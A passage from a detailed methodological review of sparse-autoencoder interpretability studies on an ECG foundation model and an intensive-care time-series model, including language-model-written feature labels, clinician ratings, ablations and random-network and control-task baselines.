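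They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on nine million of these hidden states from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large American collection of hospital recordings. After trying 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, they chose 8,192 features with 128 active on average, partly because this combination gave the most features specific to a single diagnosis (459). About a fifth of the 8,192 features are dead.

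The diagnoses are computer interpretations that Duan and colleagues took from the machine-printed reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG. Gu and colleagues had pretrained CSFM on the same collection, including the reports, so we infer that CSFM may have learned some diagnoses partly from text. If so, a feature that matches one of those diagnoses would not show that CSFM had learned to recognize the disorder from waveforms alone.

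### Features at three time scales

Sinus bradycardia is a slow heartbeat that starts in the usual place. The feature that matches it best, number 3082, has an AUROC of 0.98. In both recordings Duan and colleagues show, the feature is active on the flat line between beats and inactive from the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. Beats are 12 patches apart at 50 beats a minute and 8 patches apart at 75. A single flat patch looks the same at both rates, so the feature must depend on information from other patches. "Long gap between beats" may be a safer name than "sinus bradycardia", because they report no test on slow rhythms that start elsewhere in the heart.

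Feature 5530 has an AUROC of 0.90 for premature ventricular contractions, which are early beats that start in the lower chambers and produce a wide, oddly shaped QRS complex. The feature is active on one such beat and the pause after it, but not on the normal beats around it. This pattern supports naming the feature after these contractions better than the AUROC does, because we wouldn't expect a feature that responded to diseased hearts in general to single out that beat.

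Feature 1305 is active in each beat, just after the QRS complex in lead V4. "ST segment" accurately names this location, but the two example recordings don't show what the feature detects. It might respond to a raised segment, a lowered one, or just that moment in the beat. Location also may not distinguish one feature from another. The feature for atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating, is active on the ripple between QRS complexes, in much the same place as the bradycardia feature.

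A feature can also have a high AUROC when most of the recordings it is active in lack the diagnosis. Premature ventricular contractions appear in 3.8% of the training recordings. With an AUROC of 0.90, a cut-off that catches 78% of the affected recordings would typically also flag about 15% of the others. In 1,000 recordings, that is about 30 correct detections and 144 false ones. With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of the detections would be correct, but more cases would be missed.

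### The best feature and the best raw dimension

For each of 16 diagnoses, Duan and colleagues compared the best single feature with the best of the 768 raw dimensions of the hidden state. They also trained linear probes on all the features and on all the raw dimensions. These are AUROCs for the last layer:

| Diagnosis | Best feature | Best raw dimension | Probe on features | Probe on raw dimensions |
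|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Right bundle branch block (delayed activation on the right side) | 0.969 | 0.797 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Premature ventricular contractions | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.946 | 0.915 |
| Inferior infarct (damage to the heart's lower wall) | 0.830 | 0.642 | 0.943 | 0.896 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.712 | 0.654 | 0.874 | 0.870 |
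| Left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened left lower chamber) | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.875 | 0.853 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.946 | 0.929 |

The two diagnoses with the lowest best-feature scores depend largely on the height of the waves. We think normalisation partly explains the low scores, because CSFM receives each lead divided by its own standard deviation, which removes the absolute voltage. The probes do better, presumably by combining less direct clues.

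The average gap of 0.10 between features and raw dimensions is weaker support for the dictionary than it appears, because there were 8,192 features to choose from, more than ten times the number of raw dimensions. The main text calls the scores held-out, but this is true only of the dictionary's training. According to a table caption in the appendix, Duan and colleagues selected the best feature and the best raw dimension on the full test set, the same recordings they used to score them. Their confidence intervals keep the selected feature fixed, so they don't account for luck in the selection.

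*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) warns about a similar practice in language models, where choosing the best of many sparse-autoencoder probes on test data can make the method seem better than it is. Here chance probably inflates the scores only slightly, because the test set has about 15,000 recordings. For a diagnosis as rare as premature ventricular contractions, we estimate that the best of 8,192 pure-noise features would reach an AUROC of about 0.55, and the best of 768 about 0.54.

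A larger set of directions can also contain a better match for reasons other than chance, but this can't fully explain the features' advantage in the last layer either. The first layer's dictionary also had many more features than there were raw dimensions, yet the published scores for that layer average 0.73 for the features and 0.74 for the raw dimensions. (The paper claims that the features have an advantage at every layer, but its table contradicts this.)

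### Maximum and mean

Duan and colleagues also prepared the probes' inputs differently. To reduce each recording's 1,200 hidden states to one set of numbers, they took the maximum activation of each feature over the recording, but the mean of each raw dimension.

Suppose a premature beat covers three patches in each of the twelve leads, or 36 of the 1,200 hidden states. A raw dimension that is 5 in those states and 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 5 but a mean of only 0.15, which ordinary differences between recordings could easily hide. Duan and colleagues used the maximum for the features because averaging would dilute brief events, and the same argument applies to the raw dimensions.

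The scores for single diagnoses suggest that pooling matters. For sinus bradycardia and atrial fibrillation, which affect every lead throughout a recording, the probes on features have an advantage of only 0.001. The advantage is 0.031 for premature ventricular contractions, which are brief, and 0.047 for inferior infarcts, which show up mainly in certain leads. Averaging over all times and leads loses the most information about these last two diagnoses. We infer that pooling could account for much of the overall advantage of 0.017, though Duan and colleagues didn't test this.

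Research on text suggests the same. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders initially looked promising for probes that combine many tokens, but simple baselines achieved similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reports that the apparent advantage of pooled features shrank once the probes on raw hidden states could learn which tokens to attend to. For CSFM, rerunning the raw probe with each dimension's maximum and minimum would be an easy check.

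### Recordings from another country

Some of these doubts matter less if the dictionary also works on recordings from elsewhere that were labeled by people. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) provides such recordings, annotated by up to two cardiologists. The recordings date from 1989 to 1996, according to *ECG-image-database*, and come from a different manufacturer's machines. Gu and colleagues used PTB-XL only to test CSFM, not to pretrain it.

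Duan and colleagues ran the dictionary on PTB-XL without retraining it. On the cardiologists' broad diagnostic classes, such as infarction and conduction disturbance, the best features averaged an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.720 for the best raw dimensions. The features also matched 49 automatic measurements better than the raw dimensions did, and about 40 of these were not used to develop the dictionary. This is good evidence that the features are not specific to one hospital's machines or to the wording of its reports.

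The PTB-XL test is weaker evidence about the names. Duan and colleagues say they repeated their search for the best single feature, which suggests that they chose the features afresh on PTB-XL. A feature named on MIMIC-IV-ECG could then stop matching its name without affecting the average, if another feature took its place. Testing the names would require keeping each feature chosen on MIMIC-IV-ECG and scoring it on PTB-XL. The paper follows the same feature across both collections only in an example, where an atrial fibrillation feature is active in the expected place in one recording from each.

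A second study found the opposite ranking of features and raw dimensions. For the benchmark *ECG-InterpBench*, CADENCE's first author, Duan (2026), trained dictionaries on six heart-signal models, including CSFM, and used PTB-XL with what appear to be the same 49 measurements. This time, Duan selected the features and dimensions on training recordings and scored them on other patients. For CSFM, the best raw dimension had an average correlation of 0.301 with a measurement, and the best feature 0.266. Raw dimensions also scored higher in the other five models. Features from a dictionary of random directions averaged 0.190 in CSFM, so training does make the features more useful than random ones.

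We can only guess why the two studies disagree. Choosing on the test set seems to inflate the scores too little to explain the disagreement. Pooling is a more likely cause, since the benchmark appears to give its autoencoders one vector per recording, so its features would lack the advantage of a maximum over 1,200 hidden states. But the benchmark's dictionaries may also be worse, since they were trained on only about 15,000 recordings, compared with 150,000 for CADENCE.

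Relations between diagnoses also carried over to PTB-XL. Duan and colleagues describe each diagnosis or measurement by its pattern across all features and compare the patterns by cosine similarity. Wide QRS complexes and long QT intervals have a similarity of 0.77. That makes medical sense, because the QT interval includes the QRS complex. But this overlap also means that many recordings have both, so the patterns would be similar even if every feature responded to only one of the two.

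### Descriptions by a language model

Diagnoses and measurements cover only some of the features, so Duan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini, the best model in Sen and colleagues' tests, describe features in words. They first excluded five groups of features:

- dead features
- features that are strongly active in fewer than 20 recordings
- features that are active in more than 90% of recordings
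- features whose strongest activation is weak
- features whose activity is spread over many leads.

They added the last exclusion after a pilot in which nearly all the failed descriptions were of such features. Excluding them saves effort, but it raises the average score and may remove features for disorders that show up in every lead. The exclusions left 2,991 features, 46% of those that are not dead.

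For each feature, the labeller receives eight short stretches of ECG with the active patch marked in red, one view of all twelve leads, and a count of the leads and parts of the beat in which the feature is active. The instructions in the prompt are to base the name on place and shape, and to give a diagnosis only if the waveform clearly supports one.

The paper is inconsistent about what else the labeller sees. It says in one passage that the labeller gets no text from the machine reports, but the printed prompt includes phrases common in the reports for the feature's top recordings, along with the feature's best-matching diagnosis. Duan and colleagues found that adding the full reports raised the median score only from 0.665 to 0.670, and concluded that the reports leak nothing important. But if the labeller already had the most common phrases, this comparison can't rule out a leak.

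To test a description, the language model reads it and rates new stretches of ECG on which the feature's activation is high, medium or low. As in the describe-then-predict tests for text, the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, but Duan and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on their order. If four stretches rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by actual activation and 1, 3, 2, 4 by predicted activation, the rank correlation is 0.8.

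In a random sample of 1,000 eligible features, the median rank correlation was 0.65, and 92% of the features scored above 0.3. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.65 means ordering a random pair of stretches correctly about 73% of the time, and 0.3 means about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the typical description is clearly informative, but 0.3 is a low threshold. If the sample is representative, about 2,750 features would exceed it, or 42% of those that are not dead.

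### Why the heart is easier to describe

The features of a heart-signal model are easier to describe than those of a general forecasting model. Every beat has an R peak, so one can describe when a feature is active relative to that peak in any patient, whereas electricity load and share prices share no such landmark. The leads are standard, the time scale is known, and cardiologists had agreed on their terms long before these models existed. For example, according to *ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification Using Beat-Level Fusion Network*, the labels in PTB-XL follow a standard with 71 statements about diagnosis, waveform and rhythm.

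Where a feature is active in the waveform and which diagnosis it helps predict can also be checked against each other. The features with the largest weights in the probe for right bundle branch block are active near the end of the QRS complex in leads V1 and V2, which is where cardiologists look for that disorder. The machine reports for the recordings that activate these features most strongly also mention the block up to 25 times as often as usual. This is weak confirmation because the diagnostic labels come from the same reports, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. The location is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reports.

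A description can predict a feature's activation without identifying what is distinctive about the feature. The labeller called both feature 1576 and feature 7800 "aVR pre-QRS notch", and their descriptions scored 0.68 and 0.54. As a control, Duan and colleagues tested descriptions on features for a different concept, and the scores were near zero. This shows that a description doesn't fit just any feature, but not that it distinguishes between similar features. Swapping the descriptions of these two features would test that.

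The name may also describe an ordinary feature without using its medical term. Lead aVR is the average of leads I and II turned upside down, so a normal P wave usually appears there as a small dip before the QRS complex. We suspect at least one of the two "notches" is a P wave. The score can't detect this failure, because "small dip before the QRS complex" predicts the activation as well as "P wave" does. A cardiologist might notice it at once, but Duan and colleagues report no ratings by cardiologists. Clinicians have, however, rated a language model's labels for intensive-care records.

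### An ablation that follows from arithmetic

To test whether single features also affect predictions, Duan and colleagues trained linear predictors of left bundle branch block, a wide QRS complex, age, and death within a year on the mean of CSFM's last hidden states. For each target, they gradually reduced the feature that contributed most to the predictor's score to zero and measured how the score changed on 80 recordings. The score fell by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death within a year. Removing a random feature or a feature for atrial fibrillation did not change the scores. Duan and colleagues conclude that a single feature can be used to adjust a prediction selectively.

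We infer that most of this result follows from the arithmetic. The predictor's score is s = w · h̄ + b, where h̄ is the mean hidden state, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Leaving out constants for scaling, removing feature j, with direction d_j and mean activation ā_j, gives

change in s = −ā_j (w · d_j) = −(contribution of feature j to s)

The feature with the largest contribution is the one whose removal lowers the score most. If three features contribute 0.62, 0.10 and 0.03, the method picks the first, and removing it must lower the score by 0.62. The score must also fall linearly as the feature shrinks.

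The control results are predictable for the same reason. Duan and colleagues picked the atrial fibrillation feature because its direction is perpendicular to w, so its contribution is zero. A random direction in 768 dimensions is also usually close to perpendicular to w. The measurement does give the size of the effect, which is modest. The scores are log-odds, so a fall of 0.62 would lower a predicted probability from 95% to about 91%.

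The test avoids the problem with Mishra's ablations of Chronos, because the reconstruction is already in place before the feature shrinks. But CSFM computes nothing after the edit, since the predictor is a separate model that takes the last layer's output as input. The falling score therefore shows that the feature's direction overlaps with the predictor's weights, not that CSFM uses the feature.

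The effect on other predictions is more informative, because choosing a feature for its effect on one target doesn't determine its effect on the rest. Duan measured this in the benchmark by editing either five features or five raw dimensions, each set chosen from 768 candidates, until a predicted measurement had moved by the same amount. In CSFM, editing features moved unrelated predictions 0.94 times as far as the target, compared with 2.13 times for raw dimensions. Feature edits were therefore more selective, though they still moved unrelated predictions almost as far as the target. They were also more selective in the four other models that qualified, but only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements could be tested in each.

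To test whether CSFM itself uses a feature, one would have to edit an earlier layer and run the remaining layers. CSFM learned to reconstruct masked signals, so one could remove the feature for premature ventricular contractions, then check whether the model still reconstructs a masked premature beat and whether its reconstructions of normal beats stay the same.

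## Labels written by a language model for intensive-care records

An intensive-care record contains over a hundred series, each with a medical name such as creatinine, heart rate or urine output. A description of a feature can therefore start with the variables it involves and the hours in which it is active. Yeo, Kang and colleagues built a dictionary called TI-SAE around this idea in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). A language model then turned the lists of variables into medical labels, and clinicians rated the labels.

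The records come from MIMIC-III (28,626 stays) and MIMIC-IV (46,140 stays), two large datasets from the same hospital. Each stay covers 48 hours and up to 135 variables. Yeo and colleagues trained five types of model to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than a week, then froze each model and trained a dictionary on its hidden states. Clinicians rated labels from one of these models, a transformer that reads binned values from MIMIC-III and predicts death.

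### Three variables and a time window

The hidden states form a grid, with one for each variable in each hour in which staff measured it. Each of TI-SAE's 1,280 features has a direction d and a weight w_v for each variable v. Its activation in hour t is

a(t) = ReLU(Σ w_v (d · h(t, v)) + b)

where h(t, v) is the hidden state minus that variable's average, b is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum covers only variables measured in that hour. At most five variables can have a weight above zero when the feature reads the hidden states, and at most three when it helps to rebuild them.

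Feature 886 has the variables urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output. The first two are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The language model labelled the feature "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria means too little urine). In the four patients shown for this label, levels of both waste products rise while urine output falls.

Each feature also has up to four time windows, which Yeo and colleagues call islands. A window with centre μ and width σ multiplies the activation in hour t by

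g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

In one patient, feature 886 has a window centred on hour 33. If its width were 3 hours, the window would keep the full activation at hour 33, 61% at hour 36 and 14% at hour 39. For each patient, TI-SAE keeps 128 of the 5,120 possible windows and rebuilds the hidden states from them. A small network recalculates the windows' centres and widths for every patient, although the paper describes the windows as part of each dictionary entry. Only the variables, their weights and the direction stay the same across patients, so a label that applies to all patients can't include a particular hour.

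The weights are never negative, and they don't show whether a value is high or low. Two features, labelled "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" and "Stable Acid–Base Balance", both rely mainly on total carbon dioxide and base excess, which measure the acidity of the blood. Their odds ratios for death, meaning the odds when the feature is active divided by the odds when it isn't, are 5.50 and 0.14. If 10% of patients without the feature die, these ratios correspond to 38% and 1.5% of patients with it. The list of variables isn't enough to tell the two features apart, so the labeller has to look at the patients' values.

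This is easier with other hospital-record models. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies a model whose input symbols combine a variable with a range of values. One feature's most frequent symbol stands for a high level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, so the label can take the word "high" directly from the symbol.

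Yeo and colleagues trained a separate selector to find out which features matter for a prediction, keeping the model and dictionary frozen. The selector assigns a weight to each of a patient's windows, and these weights add up to 64. They trained it to select windows that reproduce the model's prediction on their own and whose removal moves the prediction away from the original.

### What the labeller sees

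Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote labels for the features active in more than 1% of stays, of which there are 479 in the MIMIC-III dictionary for predicting death. For each feature, it received:

- the three variables and their weights
- how often the feature is active, and its odds ratio for death
- up to ten stays with the highest activations and up to ten with the highest selector weights, including the time windows, the measured values inside them and whether the patient died.

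The language model returned a label of two to six words and a short description. This task is much easier than reading an anonymous plot, because the input is only a few values with a known medical meaning, such as creatinine readings of 1.82, 2.14 and 2.61.

That knowledge also makes the labels harder to trust. Someone who knew only that a feature involves urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output, and that its patients often die, could guess "acute kidney injury" without seeing any readings. Yeo and colleagues don't report how much the labels would change if the labeller had only the variables and the odds ratio. The prompt also lacks the low-activation examples usually included when labelling text features.

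In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reasons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues test faithfulness in two ways. They check whether a neuron responds to all and only the inputs that fit its explanation, and whether it has the causal role the explanation implies. Even the most confident explanations that GPT-4 had written for a smaller model's neurons had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A label for an intensive-care feature likewise needs separate evidence that clinicians find it plausible, that it describes the inputs the feature responds to, and that the model uses the feature as the label implies.

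### Plausible to a clinician

Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their mean ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40. Of the 120 ratings, 94 were 4 or 5, and none was 1.

Six labels received a 2, meaning "partially related but misleading", from at least one clinician. Some of these named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock that starts in the heart), although the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. Agreement between clinicians was modest, with weighted kappas from 0.11 to 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

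The clinicians saw the same kinds of evidence as the labeller, so their ratings show that the labels are reasonable summaries of that evidence, but not that the features respond to the same condition in other patients. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) includes a useful control for text features. It swaps descriptions between features at random, and the swapped descriptions score close to chance. A stricter control for TI-SAE, as for the heart-signal features, would swap labels between similar features, such as the two acid–base ones.

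Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the labels improve explanations of single predictions. For each of 50 patients, Claude wrote one explanation from TI-SAE's five most important features, including their labels, and another from the 75 measurements that Integrated Gradients scored highest. Integrated Gradients is an older method that estimates how much each measurement contributes to a prediction. Both prompts also included the patient's full table of values.

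By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the TI-SAE explanation for reasoning in clinical concepts in 39 cases and the other in 4, with 7 ties. For usefulness in deciding what to do next, they preferred the TI-SAE explanation in 23 cases and the other in 9, with 18 ties. For faithfulness, they preferred each in 4 cases, with 42 ties, but they judged only whether the text matched the analysis given to Claude, not whether that analysis matched the model. The clinicians often disagreed about individual patients. Their agreement on clinical concepts was barely above chance (kappa 0.04), partly because some called far more ties than others. When two clinicians both preferred one of the explanations, they chose the same one 68% of the time.

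GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also preferred TI-SAE on clinical concepts. Yeo and colleagues then used it to find out where the advantage came from:

| Input from TI-SAE | Input from Integrated Gradients | TI-SAE preferred | Other preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with labels | Single measurements | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Features without labels or descriptions | Single measurements | 24 | 23 | 3 |
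| Features without labels, plus statistics across patients | Single measurements | 31 | 19 | 0 |
| Features with labels | Measurements grouped by organ system | 27 | 21 | 2 |
| Features with labels | Measurements that a language model had grouped and described | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Without labels, the variables and time windows gave no clear advantage over a list of measurements. In the last row, a language model first summarised each patient's measurements, and the resulting explanations beat TI-SAE's by 39 to 11. Yeo and colleagues reply that such a summary can use different words for every patient, whereas TI-SAE's labels stay the same. That consistency is an advantage for anyone studying the model, but these comparisons don't measure it.

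They also acknowledge that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that many plausible stories can explain any behaviour after the fact. Here, Claude could have written a good explanation from the table of values alone. Giving it five randomly chosen features with their labels would show how much the choice of features matters.

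### True of the feature

A plausible label can be wrong about what activates a feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a language-model feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Yeo and colleagues found something similar when they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same intensive-care model. They had a language model label the autoencoder's features from the records of the patients who activated them most strongly. One patient's ten strongest features were all active in every patient, yet their labels included both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure). The labels seem to describe what the top patients had in common rather than what the features detect.

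TI-SAE's short lists of variables prevent the worst of these errors. If a feature can use only kidney variables, a label about the kidneys is at least about the right measurements. This isn't guaranteed, however, because a feature may use two variables that the labeller isn't shown, and the hidden state for creatinine can contain information about other variables. The feature labelled "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability", for example, gives weight to a heart-failure marker that staff didn't measure in any of the example patients.

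The rest of a label, such as "acute", "severe" or "stable", depends on how the labeller interprets the examples. Feature 931 has almost the same variables as feature 886, but is labelled "Chronic Kidney Disease with Azotemia" (a build-up of nitrogen waste in the blood). Chronic kidney disease by definition lasts for months, but the records cover only two days. Yeo and colleagues interpret this feature in one patient as early renal decline, which is a different condition.

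We infer from the formula for a(t) that some features may also respond to how often staff order tests. Suppose creatinine, urea nitrogen and urine output have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and d · h is 4 for each. With b = 0, the activation is 4 in an hour with all three measurements but only 0.8 in an hour with urine output alone. Doctors probably order more kidney tests when they suspect kidney failure, so "kidney tests ordered" might describe such a feature nearly as well as "kidney injury". Patients with frequent tests and normal results would help distinguish between the two labels.

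Yeo and colleagues don't report a test, like the one for the heart-signal features, of whether the labels predict activations in new patients. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) uses such a test, called detection scoring, for features of a medical text-search model. A test for TI-SAE should use patients who had the same variables measured, so that the variable names alone don't reveal the answer.

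Retraining provides some indirect evidence. When Yeo and colleagues trained TI-SAE and its selector three times and matched the features, the variable weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.724, and 77% of matched pairs shared at least two of their three variables. But the correlation between how strongly matched features responded to the same patients was only 0.408. The variables in a label are therefore more reproducible than the patients it applies to. (By a different measure, Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21% of the features in their ordinary dictionaries recurred.)

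### Used by the model

Yeo and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the measurements that TI-SAE selects by replacing the highest-ranked ones and recording how far the prediction moved. They replaced each measurement with the same patient's nearest other value of that variable. They did this for several shares of the measurements, up to half, and averaged the changes. TI-SAE had the largest average change on four of the five model types. For the binned transformer, it was 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the best alternative.

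This result depends on the replacement method. TI-SAE led on only two model types when Yeo and colleagues deleted the measurements, and on one when they replaced them with the variable's median. Nearest values are more realistic than medians but may be close to the originals, so each method tests something slightly different.

Much of the success also comes from the selector. When Yeo and colleagues ranked windows by activation instead, the score for the binned transformer fell from 0.086 to 0.037. For predicting death in MIMIC-III, an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a modified selector scored 0.155, slightly more than TI-SAE's 0.149, although that selector needed extra information about the variables. A selector trained directly on the hidden states scored only 0.038, so a dictionary seems to help, even one without time windows.

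Yeo and colleagues also removed features from the reconstructed hidden states. Removing the 26 that the selector ranked highest shifted the predicted probability of death by 0.170, compared with 0.099 for 26 picked at random from the selected features. Both figures include the same reconstruction error, so the difference must come from which features they removed. The edited states also go to the model's own prediction head, whereas the heart-signal study used a separately trained predictor. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses the highly ranked features as a group.

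None of these tests involves the labels, so shuffling all 479 among the features would not change any score. To test whether the model uses feature 886 as a sign of kidney injury, one could remove the feature and check whether the prediction becomes less sensitive to creatinine but not to blood pressure.

### Legibility by design

TI-SAE's features are easy to read partly because its training penalizes features that spread their weights over several categories of variables. Yeo and colleagues defined ten categories, nine medical, such as renal or respiratory, and one called "Other". A feature with 80% of its weight on renal variables and 20% on insulin has a penalty of 0.2, and a purely renal feature has none.

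With this penalty, 91.9% of features have at least two of their three variables in the same category, compared with 36.9% without it. The main text attributes the drop to removing both the time windows and the grouping by organ system, but the appendix shows that it comes from removing the penalty alone.

The 91.9% mainly shows that the penalty worked, because the penalty rewards almost the same property the percentage measures. By our count from the published variable list, three variables drawn at random would meet the criterion about 41% of the time, or 33% if "Other" didn't count as a category. Without the penalty, then, the features show no clear preference for organ systems. Another penalty, which pushes features to use different variables, may have broken up some natural groups. Even so, the organ-based organisation seems to come more from the dictionary's design than from the model.

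The organ penalty also appears to lower the score for replacing measurements, which rose from 0.149 to 0.184 without it. Yeo and colleagues attribute the rise to greater freedom in combining variables. Serious illness often affects several organs at once, so a model might well combine kidney function with consciousness. A dictionary that discourages such combinations would describe that model less accurately, though in more familiar terms.

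Without the time windows, features were active almost evenly over the 48 hours, while the score for replacing measurements hardly changed, falling from 0.149 to 0.145. The precision of a statement that kidney injury begins at hour 33 may therefore come from the shape of the window. The limit of three variables per feature is easier to defend, because without it each feature involved 22 to 37 variables and the score fell to 0.061. The limit made the features both easier to read and better at identifying the measurements that matter.

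Yeo and colleagues say that features which mix organ systems are hard to label, and they give no labels for their examples. It would be worth having Claude label these features too and asking the same clinicians to rate the labels, because language models can write a fluent label for almost anything. If these labels were rated as highly as the others, high ratings would be weak evidence that a dictionary is well organised.

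## Untrained networks, simple baselines and repeated training as controls

A good label or an accurate probe means little until we know what the same procedure yields when there is nothing to find. Several studies of signal models controlled for this in their edits by making two edits equally large, pairing features that are active equally often, or measuring the error that reconstruction adds by itself, but names and probes need their own controls.

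### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

One control is to run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of each model:

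- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random numbers of the same mean and variance in place of all its weights
- the same, but with the trained vectors for the tokens left in place
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token it reads, so that two occurrences of "cat" have nothing in common.

The version with fresh vectors serves as a baseline, because descriptions of its features should predict nothing. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each dictionary, then judged whether marked words fit a description (the fuzzing test). In the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with fresh vectors stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

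One feature in a random network is active on the word "vegetables", and its description, which names that word, scored 0.96. No learning is necessary for this. Every token enters the network as a fixed vector, and random layers preserve much of the difference between one token and another. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. If the input is x = Dz, where z lists the few active features and D holds their directions, a random weight matrix W turns it into

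Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the same few features are active, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them.

Some other high-scoring descriptions are plainly wrong. A second feature from random weights responds to the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "Découvrir". The language model described it as polite expressions of gratitude, which scored 0.946. The "cou" feature supports the view of some researchers, relayed by a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, that the finding is valid but partly due to the describing-and-scoring procedure.

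Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, and they do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. In trained models, the spread grows with depth, and some features that respond to many different tokens still have accurate descriptions. In random models, features keep responding mainly to single tokens, and the scores for their descriptions fall as the spread increases.

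Other methods separate trained from random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable concepts in a language model's raw dimensions, without a dictionary. Its AUROC was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for the same architecture with random weights.

### What a random layer does to a signal

We infer that the worry is greater for signals, because many of the names in use describe properties that one can calculate directly from the input. Slope, as a weighted sum of the values in a patch, usually survives random weights. Take a patch of two values, x₁ and x₂, and an untrained layer whose weights happen to give

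h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂

The slope x₂ − x₁ equals 3h₂ − 2h₁. For the patch (1, 3), the hidden state is (5, 4), so the slope is 12 − 10 = 2. In the same way, a linear probe can almost always recover the slope of a longer patch from an untrained network if the hidden state has at least as many entries as the patch has values.

Measuring frequency requires a nonlinear step, but a random one is enough. The fast series 1, −1, 1, −1 and the slow series 1, 1, −1, −1, each repeated many times, have the same mean and variance. Suppose an untrained layer subtracts each value from the one before it and replaces negative results with zero. Its average output over time is 1 for the fast series and 0.5 for the slow one, and flipping the signs of either series doesn't change its average. A network with hundreds of such random filters performs a rough frequency analysis before any training.

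A dictionary trained on an untrained forecaster could therefore easily contain features that correlate with trend or high frequency. Before training, Chronos has a random vector for each bin, just as an untrained Pythia has one for each token, so we expect some of its features to respond to single bins. A feature for a high bin would tend to correlate with upward level shifts, because series that have jumped upward spend more time in that bin. Running Mishra's naming procedure on an untrained Chronos would show how many of the names depend on training. We know of no such comparison for a forecasting model.

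The risk should be smaller for names that refer to context or outside knowledge, such as the biological concepts that no feature matched after Simon and Zou shuffled their protein model's weights. "Premature heartbeat" is probably closer to this kind of name than "slope" is.

### Seven time series models with and without pretraining

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared seven pretrained models with five untrained copies of each, so that the results would not depend on a single set of random weights. They froze each network, extracted its hidden states for up to 27 datasets of labelled multivariate series, and trained four kinds of classifier on those states.

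Pretraining raised the average accuracy from 66.4% to 68.9%, but the untrained copies did better in 53 of 183 comparisons. MOMENT-Large, the model that Wiliński and colleagues steered, classified 70.2% of series correctly, compared with 68.4% for its untrained copies. NuTime gained the most from pretraining, 5.2 percentage points. On the 24 datasets that every method could handle, three simpler methods without pretraining, one of them built on random filters, reached about 75%, compared with 73.1% for the best pretrained model.

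These tests measure classification accuracy, so they don't show whether trained and untrained networks contain the same features. They also leave out forecasting, which might depend more on pretraining. But they do show that an accurate classifier on frozen hidden states is weak evidence of what a model learned. A probe that separates sine waves from constant series in MOMENT therefore needs to be compared with the same kind of probe trained on an untrained MOMENT.

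### Random labels for probes

An untrained network tests whether the model had to learn anything. A different control tests the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on labels that carry no information about the property. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe in two steps: assign a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary, then relabel the texts accordingly. "Walk" might become an adjective, but it is an adjective every time. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. Its success on the real labels minus its success on the random ones is its selectivity:

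selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

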